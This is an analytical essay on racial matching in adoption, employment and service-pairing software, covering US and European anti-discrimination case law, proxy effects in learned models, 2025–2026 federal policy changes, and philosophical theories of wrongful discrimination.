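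American courts took longer to accept the association theory for sex than for race. In 2018, the Second Circuit decided the case of Donald Zarda, a gay man whose claim the Supreme Court later heard with Bostock's. Judge Sack wrote separately that the circuit's law was unsettled, because an earlier ruling implied that Title VII did not cover association on the basis of sex, and *Holcomb* was inconsistent with that ruling. *Bostock* made the question less important, since the flip test reaches the same result without a separate theory of association.

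### Other people's prejudice

Some match rules rest on a prediction that other people will treat a mixed pair badly. The state court in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) reasoned this way. Linda Palmore, a white woman, had custody of her daughter after a divorce, and began living with a Black man, whom she married. The girl's father asked for custody, and the Florida court gave it to him because it concluded that she would otherwise suffer "social stigmatization" and pressure from other children. The court did not find Palmore an unfit mother or her new husband a bad stepfather.

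The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. It accepted that prejudice was real and might affect the girl, but held that private biases could not justify the decision, because "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". This removes a common defence of match rules, that the prediction behind them is accurate. Even if a model correctly learned from past cases that children in mixed-race households have a harder time at school, under *Palmore* a court could not move a child from a parent on that ground.

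The scope of the ruling is less clear. Howe, in *Adoption, Race, and the Constitution*, says that it casts considerable doubt on the 1983 District of Columbia decision that let judges weigh race in contested adoptions. She quotes the family-law scholar Homer Clark, who read *Palmore* to mean that courts may not consider at all how living in a mixed-race household affects a child. But the ruling can also be read more narrowly. Palmore already had custody, and the state took her daughter away, whereas an agency choosing among waiting families takes the child from none of them. The ruling also concerned harm from outsiders' prejudice, and it did not directly address the claim that a Black parent can teach a Black child how to cope with that prejudice.

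### Stereotypes, small harms and majority plaintiffs

That claim is instead hard to reconcile with the 2023 Harvard ruling. The Supreme Court rejected the universities' racial preferences partly because they assumed that students of one race share a point of view. It left applicants free to write about how race had affected their own lives, provided the university judged them on their individual experience. Most match features rely on the kind of assumption the Court rejected, since they award points for shared race without any information about what a particular family knows or has lived through. Gorsuch, in a separate opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, argued that Title VI works as Title VII does in *Bostock*. If a majority adopted that view, the flip test would apply directly to private adoption agencies that take federal money.

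Two later employment cases removed obstacles that people who lost out under a match rule might otherwise have faced. One obstacle was the argument that a worker sent to another client or site had suffered only a trivial loss. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said that her department had transferred her out of a specialist unit because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular schedule and a take-home car. The Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms of the job, but that the harm need not be significant.

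In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for a lesbian and then given her old post to a gay man. Several appeals courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. An even-handed match rule can turn away both white and Black people, and after *Ames* they all have to meet the same standard to prove discrimination.

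### What defenders can still say

Good intentions do little to change how courts classify a rule. *Johnson* applies strict scrutiny even to racial classifications that a government calls benign, and *Manhart* found discrimination by an employer who bore women no ill will. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the *Johnson* majority but thought courts should judge measures meant to undo past discrimination less severely than those meant to burden groups long denied equal standing. Two other justices agreed with her. Even on her view, the rule's defenders would have to show that it helps. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a same-race bonus in a mostly white pool of families lowers Black children's chances.

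Government bodies can also accept that the rule classifies by race and argue that it passes strict scrutiny. *Johnson* indicates what they would have to show. The Court doubted that California needed to match prisoners by race when it had already assessed them and could judge each one individually, and it noted that nearly every other prison system managed without racial segregation. The federal government, which supported Johnson, thought racial separation acceptable only as a necessary and temporary response to a riot or similar threat. Justice John Paul Stevens, who would have struck the policy down at once, gave the example of two car thieves of different races with no history of violence or gangs. The policy would keep them apart because it used race to predict gang membership, and gang membership to predict violence.

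A standing match bonus has the same weakness, because it applies to every pair whether or not the child has a need that shared race would meet. An agency that used race only after documenting such a need in a particular child would have a stronger case, though it would still have to show why it could not ask directly about a family's experience and community ties. In employment, even this approach is mostly unavailable for race, because Title VII has no general defence that a racial rule serves a compelling interest.

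A subtler defence is that a match feature classifies nobody until a pair is formed. A family has no match score of its own, and over a balanced set of children its race helps as often as it hurts, so, the argument goes, the rule never ranks anyone by race. This is Field's reasoning in *Pace*, applied to pairs instead of offences, and later cases answer it in two ways. *McLaughlin* treated sorting couples into permitted and forbidden kinds as itself a racial classification. *Bostock* added that each act of discrimination against an individual is a separate violation, so an advantage with one child does not make up for a disadvantage with another. The defence is strongest before anyone has used the scores. Once a caseworker calls another family because of the ten points, the family passed over has lost out because of its race.

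### When the software learned the match

Disparate treatment has to be intentional, which makes a match rule learned from data harder to judge than one written by a person. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the trainer, the program that learns from past data, from the screener, the scoring rule it produces. Because people choose the trainer's data and the outcome it optimises for, the researchers want the law to examine those choices and require organisations to keep the data and records. An investigator could then run the flip test on every pair in the files and trace a match back to the decision to supply both people's race.

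*Bostock* points towards liability for that decision. An employer who knowingly applies a rule based on sex intends to use sex, whatever else the employer aims to do, and someone who feeds both races into a scoring tool has at least chosen to make race available to it. But the employers in *Bostock* knew what their rule was. A manager who has never tested the tool can reasonably say that nobody laid down a racial rule. That argument is much weaker if the manager keeps using the scores after an audit finds the match.

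Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against withholding race from the software as a precaution. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for one group, only a program with access to race can learn that those students do better than their letters suggest. They concede that it is not entirely clear whether this correction is legal. Pairing people raises the same dilemma, because a model given both people's race can learn to match on it, but without that information the designers cannot check whether the model is matching people by race through some other input.

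## When matching arises without using race

If an agency deletes the race field from its software, the program can no longer explicitly match people by race. It still compares them on other characteristics, and many of these correlate with race.

Suppose that 90 per cent of a city's white residents live in the north and 90 per cent of its Black residents live in the south. A tool with no race data gives ten points to any family that lives in the same half of the city as the child. If children and families are paired at random, a same-race pair lives in the same half 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and a different-race pair 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Same-race pairs gain 8.2 points on average and different-race pairs gain 1.8, a gap of 6.4 points. An explicit ten-point bonus for matching race would produce a gap of ten.

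If a share r of each group lives in its typical half of the city, and w is the bonus for sharing a half, then:

gap = w(2r − 1)²

A weak proxy has little effect on its own. With r at 60 per cent, the gap is 0.4 points. But a flexible model can combine several inputs, such as neighbourhood, school and language. If each identifies the right group 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right 97 per cent of the time. A ten-point bonus when two people's majority votes agree then gives a gap of 8.9 points. In practice these inputs overlap, because a child's school largely depends on the neighbourhood, so combining them would improve accuracy less.

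Surnames also carry information about ethnicity. Analysts without race data often estimate race from surname and address together, using a technique called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A model given both inputs can extract the same information even if nobody designed it to.

### Matches inherited from past pairings

Some recommenders need no personal details, only a record of who worked with whom. If a home-care company's managers sent Black workers mostly to Black clients, those workers will have many clients in common. A program that suggests workers who share past clients with a client's previous workers will keep matching Black workers mostly with Black clients, even though its records identify people only by number.

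The outcome a designer chooses to predict can also bring race into matching. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, that definition counts against them even when they do the job better. Similarly, a company might define a good match as one that lasts. If some clients used to end visits from workers of another race early, the program will learn to score same-race pairs higher through whatever proxies for race it has.

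Deleting every input that correlates with race would solve the problem, but it would also remove much of what makes the tool useful, including a family's distance from the child's school. Some inputs are also hard to recognise as proxies. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, describes systems that group people by web history or mouse movements. Anti-discrimination law covers such a group if someone can link it to a protected one, but Wachter finds that this is rare. Making the link is especially hard for an organisation that has kept no race data.

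### From a disparity to a legal claim

A person who loses out through a proxy usually cannot show that anyone meant to discriminate, so the natural claim is disparate impact. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had confined Black employees at one plant to the labour department, where the best-paid earned less than the worst-paid white employees in other departments. It required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for the better jobs. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was meaningfully related to job performance and both excluded far more Black people than white people.

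The Court added that an employer may not keep neutral practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. Software trained on racially matched pairings can do this by reproducing the assignments that an old rule created, even if the employer dropped the rule years ago.

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991 as a three-step test. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule as a guide since they adopted joint guidelines on employee selection in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, as with the 0.79 ratio in the earlier example.

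The rule of thumb ignores sample size. If an employer hires ten of twenty white applicants and seven of twenty Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, but chance could easily explain it. If a platform accepts 60 per cent of 10,000 white applicants and 57 per cent of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.95, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The guidelines took both situations into account, and courts also rely on tests of statistical significance.

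Workers must also show what caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), white workers held most of the better jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, and non-white workers held most of the jobs on the canning lines. The Supreme Court held that this contrast alone was not enough and that the workers had to identify the practice that produced it. That is difficult when a model combines hundreds of inputs, but under the 1991 law, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if a worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

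### Necessity and alternatives

The burden then shifts to the employer to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This defence does not cover explicit matching by race.

Whether a company can defend using a proxy depends largely on what the proxy contributes to the match. A home-care company can defend using travel time because a worker who lives near a client is less likely to arrive late. It can also defend using a shared language if the client speaks little English, but a surname has no such use. Defending a whole score is harder because the company has to show what the score predicts. If the training data record only whom past managers chose, accurate predictions show that the software imitates those managers but are little evidence of how well anyone did the job.

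Even then, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Software makes alternatives easier to find, because an analyst can retrain a model without one input, or with a different weight on it, and compare the results in an afternoon. Pennsylvania's adoption tool, which lets staff prefer families in certain counties, could instead measure each family's distance from the child's relatives and school. A family just over the county line may live closer to them than one at the far end of the preferred county.

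How much accuracy an employer must give up is a harder question. In *Wards Cove* the Court said that an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account. On a strict reading, an employer could refuse a fairer model over an accuracy loss as small as the one in the FairAdj experiment on university friendships.

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Its facts resemble a match feature. Texas awarded tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit that helped low-income, mostly Black families find homes said the state approved too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. If so, the state was in effect matching tenants to neighbourhoods where people of their own race already lived, without sorting anyone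 by race.

The Supreme Court allowed such claims by five votes to four but required "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2016 because the group had not tied the pattern to a specific policy.

### Fair totals and unfair steps

A proxy can produce many same-race pairs while each group's overall chances stay equal. The closest Supreme Court decision on equal overall results is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees it would consider for promotion to supervisor. About 54 per cent of the 48 Black candidates passed, against 80 per cent of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates (11 people) and 13.5 per cent of the white candidates (35 people), but Winnie Teal and three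 other Black employees could not be considered because they had failed the test.

The Court ruled five to four that a fair "bottom line" did not excuse the test. Title VII protects each individual's chance to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for a barrier that had unfairly stopped these four. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so a person who relies on group figures to prove a claim cannot object when the employer relies on group figures for the whole process.

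*Teal* does not settle how to treat a match effect that cancels out. Connecticut's test disadvantaged Black candidates as a group, and a later step made up for it. But an even-handed match in a balanced pool disadvantages neither group, even if a court examines the match step alone. A worker could find a disparity only by also dividing the results by the client's race. At the approval rates used earlier, 60 per cent of white workers and 40 per cent of Black workers would be approved for a white client, a ratio of 0.67, and the rates would be reversed for a Black client.

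The wording of Title VII gives some support for dividing the results this way. The provision applied in both *Griggs* and *Teal* forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees in ways that tend to deprive any individual of opportunities, and a system that keeps Black workers away from white clients can do that even if the overall totals show no disparity. However, a plaintiff who can divide the figures however she likes can find a disparity almost anywhere. *Teal* also differs because its four employees lost a promotion, whereas a worker who ranks low for one client may rank high for the next.

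The argument therefore looks strongest where the pairings are not interchangeable. Suppose a company prefers to hire people who live near each branch, and its branch in a white suburb pays more than its branch in a Black neighbourhood. The company may hire equal numbers of Black and white applicants overall, but Black applicants have a lower chance of getting the better-paid jobs. A court could treat hiring at the suburban branch as a separate practice, and under *Teal* the company could not defend it by pointing to its hiring at the other branch.

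Federal agencies were poorly placed to find effects like these because, under the 1978 guidelines, they would not usually examine the separate parts of a hiring process if its overall results showed no disparity. In *Teal*, the Court held that this policy governed only how agencies used their enforcement powers and did not limit workers' rights.

### The federal withdrawal

According to Harrold's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts as far as possible. The administration has since not only dropped cases but also challenged the doctrine itself.

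The most far-reaching step in employment came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

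Its reading would make claims about proxies very hard to win. An employer would only have to show that an input was rational, convenient or helpful, which is easy for a neighbourhood preference. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the disparity. But a neighbourhood preference has a racial effect because of residential segregation, which the employer can say it did not cause. Any alternative to the practice would also have to work just as well.

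One weak point in the opinion is its account of necessity. The Supreme Court made the employer's defence easier in *Wards Cove*, and Congress responded in 1991 by placing the burden of proof on the employer. One stated purpose of the 1991 law was to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. A standard that accepts anything "helpful" is hard to reconcile with that history. Courts do not have to follow the office's view, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers who rely on it.

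The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly forty years old. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). In December it approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

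On 8 December the commission also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) notes that investigators often began with these figures, which were rarely enough to prove a case. For matching software the loss is limited, because the reports counted workers by job category and never showed which worker went to which client.

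In January, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. In August, it proposed to do the same under Title VI for organisations that receive its money. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

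### What private suits and state law keep alive

None of this repeals a statute or overturns a Supreme Court decision. Zheliabovskii (2026) stresses in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still sue under Title VII. Tenants and home buyers can still rely on *Inclusive Communities*. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed disparate-impact claims against a company whose software screens job applicants. In May 2025, the court let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action.

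State law can go further than federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other job decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment rules on automated decisions also cover proxies. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing campaign group.

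The largest gap in legal protection is in services that depend on federal money, such as foster care. Now that the health department's Title VI rules are gone, a Black child who waits longer because a tool gives priority to nearby families must rely on state law or prove intentional discrimination.

An organisation that removes a proxy match can also face legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion test because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court found intentional discrimination against those who would have been promoted. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a race-neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the *Ricci* majority said employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A company therefore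 takes less legal risk if it tests and revises its model before launch than if it reverses results people have already received.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar definition, under which a practice is justified if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither law sets a fixed threshold like four-fifths.

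In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a practice applied to a whole neighbourhood. An electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said that people in the district tampered with meters. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper there who was not Roma, complained, and the court held that she could because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian tribunal to decide whether the company had acted for ethnic reasons, which would be direct discrimination, or whether the practice was indirect discrimination that needed justifying. Since 2024, Britain's Equality Act has given a similar right to people who share a group's disadvantage.

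British claimants also do not have to explain why a test produces a disparity, only show that it does. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40 per cent of the white rate and nobody knew why. This makes an opaque model easier to challenge than under American law, which requires claimants to show robust causality. A British employer can still show that a particular person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test.

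A match effect that cancels out is also hard to challenge in Britain, because the claimant must show that the practice disadvantages her group compared with others to whom it applies. How she defines the practice therefore matters. A preference for local staff might put her group at no disadvantage across a whole company but at a large one in a single well-paid branch.

American law differs from British and EU law mainly at the last step. American courts ask whether an alternative would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and if there is none, the employer wins. A British or EU court also weighs the benefit of the practice against the harm it does. Even if no measure worked better than distance for keeping a foster child close to relatives, a British court could still ask whether staying close justified a longer wait for children from minority groups, and an agency could lose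 on that ground alone.

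## Moral accounts of what makes matching wrong

A court that weighs the benefits of a matching practice against its harms needs some idea of what the harms are, but philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong when it is wrong. They broadly agree on a starting definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines discriminating against someone as disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. In this neutral sense, some discrimination is unobjectionable, such as a state's refusal to license drivers under sixteen.

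A clinic has ten doctors, two of them Black, and 100 patients, ten of them Black and the rest white. Under Rule A, if a Black patient asks for a Black doctor, the clinic arranges it, then moves other patients so that every doctor still has ten. Five patients ask.

Rule B applies at a firm with five white and five Black financial advisers. They share 100 clients, of whom 80 are white and 20 are Black. The firm's software gives white clients a white adviser by default. Clients can ask to change, but hardly any do. The Black advisers take the remaining clients, so they have four each while their white colleagues have sixteen.

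### The decision-maker's reasons

Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, looked for the wrong of discrimination in how the discriminator regards other people. A preference is biased, in his sense, when it rests on a belief that some people have less moral worth than others. Acting on it is wrong in itself, because the belief is false and insults the people it concerns. Other preferences, such as feeling at ease with people of a similar background, are not wrong in themselves, and neither is relying on an accurate generalisation, but either may do enough social damage to justify a ban.

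On this view, Rule A is acceptable if patients ask for a Black doctor because they expect that doctor to understand them better. Rule B is wrong in itself if the firm adopted it because managers thought Black advisers were not good enough for white clients, but wrong only because of its effects if they copied the pairings from an old spreadsheet without thinking.

The main difficulty with the theory is that the Black advisers lose the same clients whether the cause is contempt or carelessness. A defender can reply that effects count too, and that people care which of the two caused their loss. But this reply helps little with software, which has no beliefs about anyone's worth and may have learned its pairings from managers who left years ago. Munch and Steglich-Petersen, in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, still treat bias as central but argue that the fault common to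 all wrongful discrimination is a normative mistake in a more general sense, not a specifically moral one. That might let a critic fault Rule B without proving that anyone held Black advisers in contempt.

Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood, which includes both their equal standing and their autonomy. On his view, avoiding contempt is not enough to avoid such disrespect. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, addresses the common objection that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. He argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their role in shaping their own lives, not avoiding generalisations, which nobody could do. On his account, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how someone has shaped their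 life, and must not treat their choices as determined by their group.

Rule B fails this test for both advisers and clients. The firm knows what qualifications each adviser chose to earn and how well each has served past clients, but it ignores this and sorts them by race. It also assumes that white clients want white advisers when it could ask them. Rule A does better because it starts from what a particular patient has said. It is weaker in how it treats doctors, since a white doctor with years of experience in sickle cell disease may lose a patient to a Black colleague with none. The clinic can largely fix this by telling patients about each doctor's experience before they choose.

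A firm could also read every adviser's file with care and still end up with the same separate lists. Eidelson can accept that this firm showed no disrespect, because he claims only that disrespect makes discrimination wrong in itself. The result may still be wrong because of its effects on people. In an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Eidelson discusses the American argument that a government fails to treat people as individuals whenever it classifies them by race. He holds that whether it fails depends on what respect for individuality requires, so a race field in the software does not by itself show that people were not treated as individuals.

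### What a rule expresses

Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans any of the people affected. She argues that prejudice, stereotyping and departures from merit fail to explain which distinctions are wrong. Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, breaks Hellman's idea of demeaning into two conditions. The act must express that someone is less worthy than others, and the person acting must have the power to put them down. An employee who spits at her boss expresses contempt but normally lacks that power.

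A rule's meaning does not depend on anyone's intentions. Hellman describes the claim that segregated public facilities express denigration as a claim about the policy's objective meaning. This makes Rule B an easy case. Separate service for white customers has a long history in the United States as a mark of Black inferiority, and a firm that assigns work has the power to repeat it. The firm might answer that white clients trust white advisers more. That would make whiteness a reaction qualification, a trait that helps someone do a job only because of how other people respond to it. But this explains the firm's motive without changing the rule's meaning. Rule A has no comparable history, and a Black patient who asks for a Black doctor does not imply that white doctors are lesser people.

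Moreau objects that discrimination can hold people down in ways unrelated to its message. Some restaurants make waitresses wear high heels and tight clothes while waiters dress comfortably. The rule expresses something about women, but it also slows them down and gives them less say over how they look. Likewise, the Black advisers would lose three-fifths of their clients even if nobody noticed the pattern. Moreau reports Hellman's partial reply that indirect discrimination is usually a different wrong, that of compounding an earlier injustice. That account would cover software that learned Rule B from segregated assignments.

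### What a rule does to people

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* that discrimination is bad because it makes people worse off. In his view, a loss counts for more when it falls on someone already badly off, and what people deserve also matters.

Giving priority to the worse off can show a harm that a simple sum of incomes misses. Suppose each client of the advisory firm is worth $1,000 a year to the adviser. If the firm shared clients equally, each of the ten advisers would earn $10,000. Under Rule B, the five white advisers earn $16,000 each and the five Black advisers earn $4,000 each. The total is $100,000 in both cases. One way to give priority to the worse off is to take the square root of each person's income before adding. In thousands of dollars, equal shares then give 10 × √10, or about 31.6, while Rule B gives (5 × 4) + (5 × 2), or 30. Income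 is only a crude measure of how well someone's life is going.

Under Rule A, no doctor loses work and five patients get what they asked for, so the rule passes unless matched patients wait longer or get worse care. New evidence about outcomes could therefore change the verdict.

The usual counterexample to harm-based accounts is discrimination that does no harm overall. The encyclopedia entry describes a woman whose employer fires her because of her sex and who then finds a better-paid job. In Lippert-Rasmussen's terms, she suffered a local disadvantage by losing the job but no global one, because her life as a whole improved. The local disadvantage explains why the firing still counts as discrimination, but not why it was wrong if overall harm is what matters. A harm theorist can reply that employers who behave this way usually do harm, or accept that a rare harmless case shows the employer's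 bad character but does not wrong the woman.

### Freedom and subordination

Moreau thinks that no single account covers every case. Discrimination, in her view, can wrong people by subordinating their group, by denying them a basic good they need to take part in society as equals, or by denying them a deliberative freedom. She defines this in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* as freedom to decide how to live without treating certain traits as costs, and without having those traits "always before one's eyes". Her example is Craig and Mullins, a couple whom a Colorado baker refused a wedding cake because both were men. Another bakery gave them a free cake with a rainbow on top, but they did not feel this put things right. Moreau suggests that the second cake could not undo the fact that the refusal had made their sexuality an issue while they planned their wedding.

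Nobody has a right to complete deliberative freedom, since other people's choices make almost everything easier or harder to do. Moreau mainly asks whether a burden reflects the person's own choices or other people's assumptions about them. She also considers how widespread the burden is, how much it affects things the person cares about, whether most people bear something similar, and what is at stake for others.

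By these tests, Rule B denies Black advisers a freedom they have a right to. They have to consider their race when they decide whether to stay at the firm or try to win a white client, and this burden comes entirely from the firm's assumptions. The rule also gives them less power than their colleagues and makes the supposed comfort of white clients part of how the business normally runs. Moreau calls this kind of practice a structural accommodation because it quietly serves a more privileged group's needs while disadvantaging another group.

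Rule A gives patients more freedom, because those who ask need not wonder whether a doctor will judge them by a stereotype. It may take some freedom from the two Black doctors. If colleagues come to see them as the doctors for Black patients, they will be reminded of their race whenever they read their patient lists. Moreau's theory allows for this mixed result. She discusses Wackenheim, who lost his work when the authorities banned dwarf-tossing. She thinks the ban may be justified because the practice stigmatises people with dwarfism, but that he still has a genuine complaint. Rule A could be right overall and still leave the Black doctors with a similar complaint, which is a reason for the clinic to ask them as well.

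Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, doubts that deliberative freedom is a separate ground. Hellman notes that, for Moreau, denying someone this freedom treats them as less than an equal because our societies happen to value autonomy. If a society instead valued taking orders from the central government, excluding someone from that would treat them as less than an equal. Hellman suspects the real wrong is denying people whatever their society associates with equal standing, which is close to demeaning them. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, also denies that deliberative freedom is a separate ground.

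Moreau (2020), in *Discrimination Subordination And Deliberative Freedom*, replies that facts which could have been different can still explain why something is wrong. Scarcity, for example, is part of why hoarding is wrong, even though resources might have been plentiful. She adds that many policies deny people freedoms or basic goods without sending any demeaning message. Matches that arise through neighbourhood or past clients may separate people by race without expressing anything about them. Moreau can object to these matches on the same grounds as she would to an open racial rule, while Hellman needs her separate idea of compounding injustice to do so.

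### Whether it matters which group asks

Suppose the clinic extended Rule A to white patients who want white doctors. The match feature would be the same, and the clinic could still give every doctor ten patients. Some American judges and scholars hold that racial classification is wrong because race is an arbitrary basis for decisions. If they are right, the original rule and the extended one are either both acceptable or both wrong, since a white person who loses out because of race suffers the same wrong as a Black person who does.

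Moreau disagrees, arguing that the standing of the groups affects what an act does. She returns to the employee who spits at her boss. A white employee who does this to a Black boss while other white employees watch can lower his social standing, even though he outranks her. By the same reasoning, white patients who avoid Black doctors add to a long-standing pattern of treating Black professionals as second best, whereas Black patients who ask for Black doctors do not. A group's standing depends on its power, authority and treatment across many social settings, not on its share of the counterpart pool, so a group that a match rule favours in one city may still have lower standing in the country as a whole.

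An asymmetric view therefore requires someone to decide which groups have lower standing, and people disagree about that. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with American residents recruited online. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interview. In the other, 595 read about one that recommended defendants for release on bail. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm was described as favouring historically marginalised groups (affirmative), favouring historically privileged groups (discriminatory) or being equally likely to recommend similar people from any group (fair). They told a control group nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups. The descriptions named no particular groups. Participants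 then rated the algorithm for fairness and trust on scales from 0 to 6, and for objectivity and support from −3 to 3.

The fair version scored better than the affirmative and discriminatory versions on all four measures in both experiments. The type of algorithm explained about 19 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24 per cent for bail, excluding variation due to the study's other factors. Participants rated the affirmative version above the discriminatory one in hiring but rated the two about equally in bail.

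In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative version more. In bail, non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did. Each of these differences explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation. Telling some participants about past injustice in hiring or bail made no measurable difference. When the researchers asked which groups had been marginalised, 81.6 per cent of participants mentioned racial minorities. Liberals were more likely to mention them, and white participants in the bail experiment were less likely to. Lima and colleagues think such beliefs help to explain the disagreement.

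The experiments did not test matching, and it is hard to say how participants would have judged an even-handed match rule. In a balanced pool, such a rule recommends every group at the same rate, much like the fair version, but it uses race in every pair. The ratings also do not show which view is correct. Philosophers test theories of discrimination against ordinary moral intuitions, but widely shared intuitions can be wrong. For example, most Americans still disapproved of marriage between Black and white people when the Supreme Court decided *Loving* in 1967.

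### Race as a stand-in for culture

People who match by race with good intentions often have culture in mind. Wisconsin Law Journal's *00-3980 Billings v. Madison Metropolitan School District* (2001) describes a teacher who required her African American and Hispanic pupils to sit in pairs, based on a notion that African American pupils "view things in a global manner". A federal appeals court accepted that she may have meant well and that the harm may have been slight, but it refused to overlook a rule that rested only on a stereotype. She could still offer a better reason later, such as a professional judgment about these particular pupils.

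*Cultural Stereotypes Die Hard* (2006), an article in a psychiatry and law journal, also criticizes racial matching in adoption as based on a cultural stereotype, the belief that Black children belong with Black families. It describes a 1981 New York custody case, *Farmer v. Farmer*, in which a Black father argued that his six-year-old daughter would do better with him than with her white mother because society would see her as Black. Three experts testified for him about racial identity, but none would say categorically that race should decide the case. The judge gave custody to the mother.

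Using race as a measure of culture produces avoidable errors. Suppose an agency wants families with close ties to a Black community, and 70 per cent of its Black families and 20 per cent of its white families have them. If it gives points for race, it rewards the 30 per cent of Black families without such ties and misses the 20 per cent of white families who have them. Asking about these ties on the registration form would produce fewer errors, even if some families exaggerated.

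Shared race is more reliable evidence of how other people have treated someone than of their tastes or beliefs. Moreau quotes the legal scholar Sylvia Law, who wrote that Black people notice the importance of race several times a day while white people rarely think about being white. The charge of stereotyping is therefore weaker against a Black patient who wants a doctor with that experience. It still has some force, because having faced racism does not by itself make someone a good doctor, or good at teaching a child to cope with racism.

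### The cost of separation

Both rules also reduce contact between people of different races, though no single pair would notice this effect. If the clinic assigned patients at random, about 26 of its 100 pairings would be interracial. Rule A reduces that number to about 18. At the advisory firm, random assignment would produce about 50 interracial pairings, and Rule B produces none.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that people who want only about a third of their neighbours to be like them can still end up in largely separate districts. Arneson (2006) concludes in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* that none of these individual choices need be wrong, even when together they do great social harm, at least on moral principles that do not judge acts only by their consequences.

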